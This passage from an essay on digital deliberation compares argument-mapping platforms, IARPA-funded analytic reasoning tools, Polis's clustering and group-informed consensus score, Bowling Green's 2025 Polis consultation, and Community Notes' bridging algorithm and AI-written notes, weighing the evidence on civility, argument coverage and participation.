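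A mandate doesn't make participants representative either, and it could make them less so. If the council promised to follow the Mill Street map, shopkeepers who feared for their trade would have a stronger reason to recruit their friends, while people who rarely use the street would still stay at home. The People's Assembly attracted mostly educated, wealthier men, so its organisers added a second stage with a random sample of the population. According to Participedia, vTaiwan's volunteers were probably also better off than average.

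The second claim has better support, provided that somebody with power has to do more than acknowledge the result. In Taiwan, after a citizen petitioned against the "user-hostile" tax-filing system, participation officers organised workshops that led to its redesign, according to RadicalxChange's *The Missing Half of Open Government*. By contrast, *Intra-Party (digital) Deliberation*, by Lupato Garcia, Meloni and Spada, compared two party platforms and found that both had generally been disconnected from party decisions and had suffered significant backlashes. The platforms were Plaza Podemos, which the Spanish party Podemos ran from 2014 to 2019, and the British Labour Party's Policy Forum. Spada also worked on the Italian experiment, whose participants had only a limited promise of influence.

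It is also hard to say what a decision-maker should promise to do with an argument map. A petition has one demand and a number of signatures. The Uber consultation ended with seven statements that a ministry could accept or reject one by one. A map sets out competing ideas with reasons on both sides, so a council can't simply agree to adopt it. The council could promise a written answer to each idea, which would have meant 78 answers for the Italian map and up to 290 for the forum. Someone would still have to make that promise, though a tidy map would make it easier to keep.

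### Institutions that outlast their sponsors

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that deliberation needs lasting public institutions as well as technology. McKinney and Chwalisz (2025), in *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation*, distinguish five things people may mean by scale:

- scaling out: more people in one process;
- scaling up: processes at higher levels of government, including the global level;
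- scaling across: more processes on more subjects;
- scaling deep: more influence on decisions and public debate;
- scaling in: better deliberation within each process.

They think AI could most obviously help with scaling out, for instance by facilitating many small groups at once. Scaling deep depends mainly on long conversations with politicians and officials from different parties, and they question whether AI is the right place to start. They also worry that very large processes would lose the trust people build over coffee between sessions. Their argument concerns assemblies in which people talk and listen in real time, and they don't count voting in Polis as deliberation on its own. Most argument mapping would also fall outside their definition, because contributors write at different times, but it faces the same problem of influence.

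Their main example is Arantzazulab, a democracy laboratory in Spain's Basque Country that opened in 2020. It trains organisers, connects officials with one another and helps public bodies set up assemblies. By 2025 the region had one-off and permanent assemblies at local and provincial level, whereas five years earlier it had none. This is a single case, and DemocracyNext works with the laboratory. McKinney and Chwalisz say they do not yet know which parts of its success other regions could copy.

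Taiwan offers a similar contrast on a small scale. vTaiwan continues without direct government support, with five to seven active volunteers and about 50 people at each event, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. When the volunteers wanted changes to a new anti-fraud law, they submitted a proposal through Join. The proposal passed the threshold, and a follow-up meeting was planned for October 2025.

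## Whether structured debate produces better results

The four explanations all assume that argument maps were worth having. If people who argue in a map are no more polite, thorough or accurate than people who argue in a forum, it hardly matters why so few people used the maps.

"Better" could mean that participants treat one another more civilly, cover more of the arguments or reach sounder conclusions, or that readers learn more. A platform can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, Mill Street's residents might debate politely but overlook deliveries to the pharmacy.

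### Civility

The clearest result in favour of maps concerns civility and comes from a randomised trial that Klein ran with people recruited through social media advertisements, nearly all of them in Britain. Klein reports that participants discussed eight New York Times articles, on subjects including vaccination, white extremism and British nostalgia. More than 400 used a forum with threaded replies, and more than 400 others used the Deliberatorium. Nobody moderated either discussion, so moderators can't have caused a difference in tone, as they partly could have in the Italian experiment.

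Klein scored the posts with Perspective, a Google program that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The 915 forum posts averaged 0.19 and the 812 map posts averaged 0.14. Posts that scored above 0.3, which Klein counted as highly toxic, were twice as common in the forum as on the map.

He thinks people in a forum compete for attention as new posts pile up, and that one way to get noticed is to be more extreme than everyone else. In a map, a point keeps its place however many others follow it, so people have less to gain from being extreme. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. People may write more soberly because the program asks them for a question, an answer or an argument instead of giving them an empty box. The gap between forum and map should widen as the crowd grows if competition for attention is the cause, but stay about the same if the prompts are.

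Both discussions were fairly mild, and Klein wants to repeat the trial with more hostile communities. He also admits that Perspective makes mistakes. It gave a sarcastic remark about somebody's expertise 4 out of 100, and gave 76 to a sympathetic comment that repeated an insult to condemn it. If map users replaced open insults with sarcasm, the scores would not show it. Klein built the Deliberatorium, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

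Morrell, Spada and Smith (2022), in *The Effects of Argument Visualization Platforms and Empathy Induction on Emotions*, report on another experiment, in which more than 1,500 people took part in a trial of two platforms for discussing online news, the Deliberatorium and Polis (where people vote on short statements). Some groups also did an exercise in seeing things from another person's point of view. Neither the platforms nor the exercise significantly reduced the negative feelings that participants reported. Morrell and colleagues think this was probably because people didn't know the platforms and found them frustrating.

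This may be the same trial as Klein's, or overlap with it, since he thanks Spada for his help. If so, the map made posts politer without making the people who wrote them feel any better, much as in Italy. An organiser who mainly wants to stop abuse might accept that, but one who needs people to come back next month probably shouldn't. We can't tell from the result about feelings whether Polis or the Deliberatorium had the more toxic posts.

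### Coverage of arguments

In Italy, the map had far fewer ideas than the forum but more than twice as many arguments about each one. That is better coverage if the party needed to choose between three well-known electoral laws, but worse if it suspected that everyone had missed the best option and wanted more ideas.

Counting posts also can't show what a group has left out, so researchers need a separate list of the arguments people could have made. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) used such a list in two preregistered trials, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. Two of the researchers sorted survey answers into distinct arguments and wrote a brief explanation of each. Participants then held ten-minute discussions in groups of four or five. In some groups, a language model checked which arguments nobody had raised, and a bot picked one at random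 and asked whether the group had considered it. The bot broadened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI.

Builders of argument maps had promised to make gaps visible, and the bot did something similar for people who were just chatting. Nobody had to choose a node type or find the right branch. The trials have their own limits, though. The bot's builders ran them, ten minutes is a short time to think of everything, and someone had to collect and sort the arguments beforehand. That list was a kind of argument map without the links. Somebody would have to make such a list for a question as local as Mill Street, and a bot working from a list can't suggest an argument that the survey missed.

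### Soundness of conclusions

Many intelligence agencies train their analysts in "structured analytic techniques", which are set procedures for tasks such as comparing rival explanations of the same evidence. Yet Dhami et al. (2019) noted that there was little evidence of how analysts apply these techniques or whether they work.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched its CREATE programme in 2016. The programme paid four university teams, including those behind SWARM, TRACE and BARD, to build software that would help groups reason together. IARPA also hired a separate team to test all four systems against individuals using ordinary office programs.

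Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Individuals vs. BARD* that that independent test relied on volunteers who received little compensation, and so many left that the testers stopped early without any statistically useful data. People dropped out during training roughly in proportion to its length. The remaining evidence comes from experiments the projects ran on their own software.

The table gives the results of three of them in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. A difference of 1 means the average score was one standard deviation higher with the tool than without it. Researchers usually call a difference above 0.8 large.

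| Tool | People using the tool | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARD | 25 teams of six to nine people | 58 individuals with Google's office programs | 1.4 to 2.2, depending on the problem |
| BARD without the group features | 29 individuals | 30 individuals with blank Word documents | 0.85 |
| SWARM | groups of professional analysts | the analysts' usual tools and methods | 1.37 |

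These effects are very large, but they don't all support the same conclusion. BARD's users draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. The program then works out how new evidence should change every probability in the diagram. One of the test problems involved a common mistake. If either rain or a sprinkler could have wet a lawn, a wet lawn makes both more likely. Learning that it rained should then lower the sprinkler's probability to its original value. People tend not to lower it enough, but BARD makes the adjustment automatically.

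In the team experiment, participants worked on three such problems over five weeks. Each team member had to attempt a step alone before seeing the others' work. The BARD teams earned 41 per cent of the available marks on average, and the individuals earned 17 per cent. The comparison does not separate the effect of the software from the effect of working in a team. Korb and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested teams using Google Docs, but they think it highly unlikely that such teams would have beaten BARD on these problems.

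The experiment with individuals helps to separate the two effects. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) removed BARD's group features and still found a large advantage. The advantage rose to 1.62 when they counted only the questions that the problems explicitly asked. But people with the tool had up to three and a half hours for training, compared with one and a half for the others. Participants were also grouped by the dates they signed up for, which is weaker than random assignment.

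BARD seems to help people solve problems about probability. The problems stated the probabilities and had correct answers, which made them ideal for a program that calculates. Most disagreements among Mill Street's residents lack these features. No network can calculate how much trade is worth giving up for a safer walk to school. Unlike BARD, an ordinary argument map doesn't calculate anything.

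SWARM is closer to a discussion that a council might hold. Its users write one report together, with a chat window beside it and an optional "lens kit" of analytic techniques. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) found that groups of professional analysts on the platform wrote much better-reasoned reports than analysts produced with their organisations' normal methods. The difference was 1.37 standard deviations, which would put the average SWARM report above about 91 per cent of the others if the scores followed a bell curve. Some of this gain may come from having colleagues, since analysts often work alone.

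SWARM's experiment measured how well people reasoned, but a well-reasoned report can still be wrong. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested how often better-reasoned arguments have more accurate answers. The researchers collected 279 written arguments from teams that had worked on problems with known answers, showed them to raters in pairs, and asked which was better reasoned. When one answer in a pair was more accurate, novices chose its argument 62 per cent of the time and experts in judging reasoning chose it 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Good reasoning is therefore an imperfect sign of accuracy. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes two experiments that found practical limits on how reliably people can apply the US agencies' official standards for good analysis.

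Marcoci and colleagues could have used the same collection of arguments to test the effect of structure more directly. Half the teams followed a procedure in which members worked alone for 24 hours, then shared their answers and tried to agree. The others could organise themselves as they liked and talk from the start. The researchers had planned to compare the accuracy of the two procedures, but left the comparison out of their paper because it had no bearing on whether the rating method worked.

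The TRACE team compared different amounts of structure. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) reported that a light structure was more effective than a rigid one. In a later experiment, the team compared people who reasoned without help, people who followed a technique with steps in a fixed order, and people who used TRACE, which let them move freely between tools. The TRACE group reasoned best. Participants were members of the public with university degrees, and the TRACE team had an obvious interest in the result. Still, both structured options aimed to improve reasoning, so the experiment suggests that forcing people through a sequence can reduce the benefit. An argument map that requires people to choose a type and a place for each post before submitting it is more like the fixed sequence.

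According to the University of Melbourne, where the SWARM team worked, SWARM was the only project that IARPA offered to keep funding. In April 2020, about 100 researchers from eight Australian universities used the platform to write a report on how the country might relax its Covid restrictions. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* reports that they delivered it to the health minister and the chief medical officer after three weeks. This is good evidence that a large group can work on the platform under pressure, but not that the report was better than one they would have written by email.

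After paying for four structured systems, IARPA moved much of the work from the user to the software in its next programme, REASON. Rieber, who had managed CREATE, told DefenseScoop that structured techniques and the training for them took time that busy analysts often didn't have. REASON was to suggest evidence and lines of reasoning automatically while an analyst wrote an ordinary report (IARPA, 2022).

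### What people learn

Some of the best evidence that argument mapping benefits the people who do it comes from teaching. Korb and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Claudia Alvarez Ortiz in which students who spent a semester on argument mapping improved their critical thinking test scores by, at best, about 0.6 standard deviations more than students on other courses. On a bell curve, that would put the average mapping student ahead of about 73 per cent of the comparison students.

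It takes a lot of practice to get that far. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week seminar in which undergraduates met weekly to analyse extracts from philosophy papers, using software to draw the structure of each argument. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random, so it can't fully rule out that keener students chose the seminar. A semester of any demanding exercise with a good teacher might also sharpen people's thinking.

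Most visitors to a public platform would only read maps, not make them as the students in these courses did, and they may not learn as much. Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues (2022) studied a similar case at Delft University of Technology in *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates*. They tested whether a summary of a debate would help readers remember the arguments against their own view.

The experiment had 212 participants, all with strong opinions on school uniforms, capital punishment or choosing the sex of a baby. Each saw a page with 18 comments, which together made three arguments for a proposal and three against. A quarter of participants saw only the comments. The others also saw a summary listing arguments from both sides, with a message encouraging them to read it. For some, the message used a style of persuasion chosen to suit their personality. Everyone then said whether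 each of ten arguments had appeared in the debate.

Neither the summaries nor the personalised messages made a significant difference. On average, people were right about 64 per cent of the arguments against their own view and 68 per cent of those for it, so they showed little sign of the bias the summaries were meant to correct.

But the test may have been a poor one. Three of the five opposing arguments that each person judged had appeared on the page, so anyone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 60 per cent, almost as high as the actual average. People recognised 82.5 per cent of the arguments they had seen, but correctly answered "no" for only 42.6 per cent of those they hadn't. The page was also easier to read than most online debates, so a summary couldn't save much effort. It had just 18 comments, which had passed quality checks, and participants could take as long as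 they liked. Rieger and colleagues also designed the experiment to detect a moderate effect, so it could have missed a small one.

After reading, people who had seen a summary moved towards the middle by 0.9 to 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.6 for those who hadn't. Rieger and colleagues hadn't planned to test this and treat it as an idea for another study. It would be odd for a summary to soften people's opinions without helping them remember the other side's arguments, but perhaps people can come away thinking the other side has a case and forget the details. The summaries were flat lists, so the experiment didn't test whether readers would remember more from a map with links.

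### What a tree of claims leaves out

Some critics think the structure itself makes debates worse because it breaks reasoning into pieces that no longer mean quite the same thing. Suppose Mill Street's council proposes to close the street for one hour a day, and someone builds this tree:

- A: The council should close Mill Street to cars from eight to nine every morning.
  - B, supporting A: The street would be safer with fewer cars.
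    - C, supporting B: Drivers race along it late at night.

C is a good reason to believe B, and B is a good reason to do A, but C is not a reason to do A because the street would reopen long before the racing starts. Someone reading down the branch sees a proposal backed by a well-supported argument, even though that support is irrelevant to the proposal.

The baker notices the problem, but the map has no place for her to record it. She can't object to B, to C, or to the link between them, because both claims are true and C does support B. She could write under A that the closure would do nothing about racing at night, but that isn't a reason to keep the street open in the morning. Kialo-style voting won't help either, because votes on C would measure only its effect on B, which is large.

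A Kialo user complained more generally that the site offered no proper way to argue about whether one claim was relevant to another. Users could comment, but comments were easy to overlook and didn't count towards the scores.

A platform can fix the tree by letting people attach arguments to links as well as claims. The baker could then attach "A morning closure makes the street safer only in the morning" to the link between B and A. Untrained people can dispute links with some help, as the D-BAS trial showed. But the map becomes more complicated. A tree with *n* claims has *n* − 1 links, so people can dispute 2*n* − 1 things instead of *n*. That means five things instead of three in this example, and 261 instead of 131 in a debate with 131 claims. Every argument about a link also adds a new link that someone else may want to dispute.

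Readers also have to work out that the baker's note makes C irrelevant to the proposal but doesn't affect other support for B, such as a claim about traffic at the school gate. A moderator could avoid this by splitting B into "safer in the morning" and "safer at night" and moving C under the second. The map would be easier to read, but any reason that applies at both times would have to appear twice, and stating each point once was one of the main attractions of a map.

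Another complaint is that the most useful contributions to a debate are often neither for nor against. They may clarify the question, replace it with a better one or show that it no longer matters. For example, somebody on Mill Street might ask why the school gate has to open onto that street. In IBIS that question could become a new issue, so the complaint applies mainly to sites that put every point under a single claim. Kialo has replied that its users can also set up debates with several competing proposals.

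Personal stories are harder to map. A father writes that a van knocked his daughter off her bicycle outside the bakery, that the driver was looking for somewhere to park, and that she now refuses to cycle to school. A mapper could turn this into "A child has been injured on Mill Street", which is accurate and supports closing the street but omits how the accident happened, how it affected the child, and the suggestion that parking might be the real problem. Splitting the story into three nodes would keep those details but lose the order of events that connected them.

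Even professional analysts use stories to reason. In *The role of narrative in collaborative reasoning and intelligence analysis*, Saletta, Kruger and colleagues (2020) studied two teams of 17 trainee analysts from an Australian government agency. The teams used SWARM to investigate a fictional bombing and decide whether to hold or release four suspects. In the chat window, they kept proposing short, incomplete stories about what a suspect might have done and why, then checked them against the evidence and one another. Most of the researchers belonged to the SWARM project. The study had no comparison group working without stories, so it can't show that the stories improved the final reports.

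In SWARM, analysts could tell these stories in a chat window and then put their conclusions in the report. The Deliberatorium's students at Naples had to find their own place for such stories, which may be one reason so much of their conversation happened outside the map.

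## Platforms that grew by asking participants for less

Contributors to an argument map have to write a point, choose its type and decide where it belongs. Polis and Community Notes attracted more participants by asking most of them only to vote on or rate what others had written. Polis gathers opinions on a public question, and Community Notes selects corrections to attach to posts on the social network X. Both use a bridging score, which favours statements approved by people who usually disagree with one another.

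### How Polis works

An organiser opens a Polis conversation by describing the topic and entering some statements for the first visitors to vote on. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Anyone can add a statement of up to 140 characters, but nobody can reply to one. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021) that they left out reply threads to make it harder for individuals to drag a conversation off topic.

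On Mill Street, the baker might agree that the pavement is too narrow and disagree that the shops would lose customers. She could then add "Most of the bakery's customers come on foot". The program would show her statement to other people but wouldn't link it to the claim it answers.

The program stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people vote on only some statements, so the program fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

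With 100 statements, each person's votes form a row of 100 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces each row to two numbers by finding the two combinations of statements that best capture how people's votes differ. Each person becomes a dot on a two-dimensional plot, close to others who voted similarly.

People who vote on only a few statements land near the middle, because the program fills in their missing votes with averages. To correct for this, it multiplies their distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, the distance doubles. Small and colleagues call the correction "somewhat ad hoc".

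Finally, the program sorts the dots into groups. It tries two to five groups and finds the number that makes them most compact and best separated. To keep the display from flickering, it changes the number only after the same one has come out best four times in a row.

Reducing people's votes to a two-dimensional picture can lose a lot of information. In the Uber consultation in Taiwan, the two dimensions captured only about 28 per cent of the variation in votes, though some of the rest was probably noise. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) points out that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and doubts that grouping participants this way is a sound basis for supporting deliberation.

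### The group-informed consensus score

Polis uses the groups to find statements with support on all sides. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting for too much. A statement with no votes gets ½, and one with a single "agree" gets ⅔ instead of a perfect score.

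Suppose 400 people vote on Mill Street and Polis finds a group of 300, mostly parents, and a group of 100, mostly shopkeepers and their customers. Everyone votes on two statements:

- A: Close the street to cars all day.
- B: Close the street to cars around school hours, except for deliveries.

| | Agree in the group of 300 | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
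| A | 285 | 10 | 74% | 286/302 × 11/102 ≈ 0.10 |
| B | 195 | 60 | 64% | 196/302 × 61/102 ≈ 0.39 |

A wins a plain majority vote, but B's score is almost four times A's. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, says the score should counter the "tyranny of the majority" and that even one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring highly.

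The 100 shopkeepers and customers therefore count for as much as the 300 parents. That may be fair if the council wants a scheme that both sides will tolerate, but it gives a small group nearly a veto. The score can also favour a statement with less even support. With two large groups, a statement with approval from all of one group and half of the other scores about 0.50, slightly more than the 0.49 for a statement with 70 per cent approval in each group.

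The result also depends on how the program groups participants, which other researchers can't fully check. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. He could not reproduce the reported groups from the published votes, because each update starts from the previous one and the data don't record the steps in between. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, it differed from the reported number in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily better, but if an organiser announces that the public "falls into two camps", a different calculation might have found four. The program also always divides participants into at least two groups, even when they largely agree.

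The order in which Polis shows statements also favours agreement. It gives priority to statements that are new, that separate the groups, or that people have agreed with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone accepted gets 121 times the priority of one everyone rejected, if the two separate the groups equally well. Participants may think the public is more united than it is, and an unpopular statement may never get enough votes for a reliable estimate. A software bug switched this preference off between March 2025 and July 2026.

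### Bowling Green

In 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents what they wanted for the community over the next 25 years. The county, which includes Bowling Green, has about 150,000 residents. *We Asked. You answered*, the official report, counts 7,890 participating residents and 1,034,868 votes in 33 days. County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* reports 3,940 ideas and says fewer than 200 people usually attend the county's public meetings.

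Each participant voted 131 times on average, which covered only about 3 per cent of the ideas, so nobody had an overview of the discussion while taking part. Google's Sensemaker, a program that uses a language model, later sorted the ideas into topics. The project team estimated that this saved 28 days of work, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*.

The ease of voting does not fully explain the turnout. Volunteers recruited people at soup kitchens, rural diners, flea markets, a college basketball game and the queue for driving licences. The county advertised on social media, worked with schools and the local press, and took library iPads to areas with less access to technology. Bowling Green had also already used Polis in 2018, for a conversation that drew over 2,000 participants, over 600 statements and nearly a quarter of a million votes, according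 to *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report*.

Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, writes that the participants in 2025 closely mirrored the community. This seems hard to confirm from the conversation itself because, according to the official report, the organisers stored no demographic data. She and others also describe the turnout as about a tenth of the population. That is roughly right for the city, but the site was open to the whole county, and the 7,890 participants were about 5 per cent of the county's population.

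Apolitical reports that more than half the ideas won agreement from at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. The county's question probably helped, since it asked for wishes without mentioning their cost. A resident could agree to a new museum, an amphitheatre and wider roads without choosing which to pay for. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poor at ranking options, and had considered letting participants mark a statement as important to them.

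Eight groups of local leaders later volunteered to review the results and choose among the ideas. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) presents nine priority initiatives drawn from their reports. Some of the residents' wishes are easy to recognise in the plan, such as developing the riverfront, for which the county has also sought federal money. Others have become very general. The official report highlighted a wish for less traffic on Scottsville Road, but the closest match in the summaries of the nine initiatives is a promise of "comprehensive solutions to our workforce transportation needs". Without a record of the reasons for each choice, residents can't easily tell why an idea was kept or dropped.

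According to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*, the pollster Scott Rasmussen wanted to use the same platform for a later national project, We the People, with about 2,500 Americans from every congressional district. His team randomly chose a nationally representative sample, so the project avoids Bowling Green's reliance on people who chose to take part.

### A more typical conversation

Most Polis conversations are much smaller than Bowling Green's. In the table, the figures for the typical conversation, Germany and Austria come from Gelauff.

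| Conversation | Participants | Statements | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (median of 119) | 332 | 128 | 10,449 |
| Bowling Green, 2018 | over 2,000 | over 600 | nearly 250,000 |
| Aufstehen, a German political movement, 2018 | 33,547 | not given | over 2 million |
| Austria's climate assembly, 2022 (five conversations) | over 5,000 | not given | not given |
| Bowling Green, 2025 | 7,890 | 3,940 | 1,034,868 |

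Gelauff excluded 94 conversations with fewer than 100 voters, so even the typical figure overstates participation. Argument-mapping trials also reached a few hundred people, so asking participants for less doesn't attract large numbers by itself. The largest conversations also had the backing of a political movement or a government.

It makes taking part quick. Half of participants spent less than about four minutes on their first visit, and the median number of votes was 28. Only about 16 per cent wrote a statement.

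The number of statements in a conversation has little effect on how long people spend or how many votes they cast. The median participant voted on 93 per cent of the statements in conversations with few of them and 15 per cent in open-ended ones, but people spent about the same time on both. Gelauff estimates that 10 per cent more statements bring only about 2 per cent more votes per person. A growing conversation can therefore take in any number of ideas, but each participant votes on a smaller share of them.

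Organisers still have to moderate. Across the conversations that Gelauff could classify, they rejected about 45 per cent of submitted statements, and the program never notified the participants who wrote them. But a Polis moderator has less to do than the moderator of an argument map, because they only decide whether a statement stays in. Duplicates become more common as a conversation grows, as they do in a map, but in Polis they mostly waste votes.

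The accounts of these conversations don't report moderators' hours, so we can only estimate the time saved. If a moderator spent two minutes on each of Bowling Green's 3,940 ideas, the work would have taken about 130 hours, plus any time spent on rejected ideas. At the Italian map's rate, moderating the same crowd would have taken about 2,200 hours. Neither figure includes the hours volunteers spent at diners and flea markets.

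### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Community Notes began in January 2021, when X was still called Twitter. Volunteers write short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

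Unlike Polis, Community Notes doesn't sort people into groups. It gives each rater and each note a position on a scale of viewpoints, which it learns from past ratings without asking anyone about their politics. It then predicts each rating as follows:

predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general mean is the same for every rating. The rater term is higher for people who rate most notes generously. The product of viewpoints is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and a note appears only if this term is high.

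Suppose ratings run from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful), the general mean is 0.3 and every rater term is zero. Ninety raters with a viewpoint of +1 all give the first note a 1, and ten raters with a viewpoint of −1 all give it a 0. A note term of 0.2 and a note viewpoint of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Each group gives a second note an average rating of 0.8, which fits a note term of 0.5 and a note viewpoint of zero.

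The first note has the higher average rating, 0.9 against 0.8, but the second has the higher note term. Another thousand supporters with a viewpoint of +1 would raise the first note's average but leave its note term at 0.2. In practice the program estimates all of these numbers at once from incomplete ratings, so they never fit this neatly.

Few notes are rated helpful enough to appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already reached a verdict, 10.4 per cent were rated helpful, 9.0 per cent were rated unhelpful, and about four in five were undecided. The share of all notes that ever appear must be lower still, because many never attract ten ratings.

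The notes that do appear seem to be good. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on Covid-19 and vaccines in which 97 per cent were entirely accurate. But a correct note stays hidden if one side dislikes it, so the system works least well where people disagree about the facts.

### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only humans rated them. X opened Community Notes to AI writers on that basis in September 2025. The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, built by the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, to which Miller and colleagues belong. It looks for posts on which users have requested a note, drafts several notes and discards those that raters seem unlikely to approve. After publishing a note, it checks the ratings every minute and may delete the note after as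 few as three ratings.

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those X showed, while using only 22 per cent of the ratings. A year after AI writers arrived, X was showing 86 per cent more notes a day than before. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had no human-written note and 30 per cent had no AI-written note.

Figures from Miller and colleagues, who describe the AI notes as an addition to human work, suggest that the notes partly replaced it. If X showed 100 notes a day before and 186 afterwards, and the Community Writer supplied 52 per cent of the later total, everyone else together supplied about 89. The 86 per cent rise and the 52 per cent share come from different months, so this is only a rough estimate, but a modest fall in human writing would not be surprising. The Community Writer's note came first on 60 per cent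 of the posts where another writer also proposed one. Someone who finds a good note already there has less reason to write another, just as people have less reason to add a point that is already on an argument map.

Raters' time is now scarce, and the Community Writer saves it by not proposing notes it predicts will fail. This suits volunteers, who would rather rate notes that will appear. But people can't approve a note they never see, so the program's predictions now affect which notes they can choose from. Humans still decide which notes X shows, and anyone can write a note that the AI discarded.

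### Reasons, replies and second thoughts

Polis reached these numbers by giving up most of what an argument map records. If 60 shopkeepers and customers agree to close Mill Street around school hours, the council learns that they would accept it but not why. Some may care about the children, while others may expect parents to stop for bread. If the council later changed the hours, it couldn't tell from the votes whose support it would lose. Participants can put reasons into their statements, but someone who votes against "Close the street because the pavement is too narrow" may be rejecting the closure or only the reason.

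Polis also doesn't let participants reply to each other. Small and colleagues write that it assumes no relationship between statements, except that people can compare them. Someone may see the baker's remark about customers on foot without having seen the claim about lost trade, and someone worried about trade may never see her remark.

Only about 8.5 per cent of participants returned for a second session, by Gelauff's count, though the program may count some returning visitors as new. Those who vote on the first day and leave never see what others write later. To reword a statement, an organiser has to reject it and enter a new one, which starts without any votes.

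Community Notes keeps a little more of the argument, since a note usually gives a source and raters can say what is wrong with it, for example that it misses the key point. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a feature X introduced in February 2026. X's language model, Grok, drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions, which brings back revision without asking contributors to do the rewriting.

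### Polling or deliberation

Critics such as McKinney and Chwalisz argue that Polis on its own is not deliberation, and it does resemble a poll. In deliberation, people hear one another's reasons and may change their minds, while a Polis participant can vote on 28 statements in four minutes without seeing a reason for any of them. Polis may even be a worse poll than an ordinary one, because its participants are usually self-selected.

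Lukensmeyer describes both methods favourably. In the assembly she describes in Fort Collins, Colorado, 20 residents chosen by lottery spent 30 hours over two weekends considering the future of a former stadium site. They questioned experts, heard from advocates and talked in small groups. They recommended a mixture of uses that none of the organised interest groups had proposed, and the city's voters later backed it. The assembly took 600 hours of participants' time. Bowling Green's million votes took about 2,600 hours at nine seconds a vote, roughly the typical pace in Gelauff's data, but each person spent only about 20 minutes, voting alone.

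Small and colleagues, who designed Polis, acknowledge that it fits the definition of a "wiki survey", a survey whose respondents help to write the questions. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* calls it reasonable to ask whether Polis surveys a population or develops consensus, but does not answer the question.

Their main reply is that an ordinary poll could not have produced the same results, because the pollster writes the questions in advance. In the Uber consultation, people on the taxi drivers' side rejected a statement that drivers had bad manners but didn't dispute that the taxi service could improve. Participants can keep rewording statements until one wins support from both sides, which is part of a negotiator's job. A speaker in a transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive, likewise argues that polls force people into a few fixed positions, while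 methods like this one are "generative".

The reply is only partly convincing about who sets the agenda, because organisers still write the opening statements, typically 23, and reject many of those participants submit. It is less convincing about changing minds. Polis can show participants the picture of the groups while they vote, and its designers hoped that seeing common ground would help people move past a deadlock. But in 2021 they acknowledged that no study had examined how the picture affects behaviour. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by a summary chosen by another voting method than by the Polis summary.

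Many organisers avoid the problem by using Polis as one stage of a longer process. Austria's climate assembly, which met over six weekends, took the results of its Polis conversations as input. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a version tried by vTaiwan's volunteers that also recorded changes of opinion. In December 2024, 104 people voted in Polis on the regulation of AI, and 44 attended a workshop in Taipei three days after the vote closed. The organisers measured opinions before and after the workshop discussion, so they recorded changes only among the people who attended.

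## Whether language models remove the old obstacles

Polis and Community Notes attracted people partly by recording less of their reasoning. Language models may make that omission unnecessary, because a program can now turn ordinary speech or writing into an argument map. The Mill Street resident could type her three sentences just as she did on the forum. The program would split them into nodes, place each one on the map, and detect that a shopkeeper had already raised the point about lost trade.

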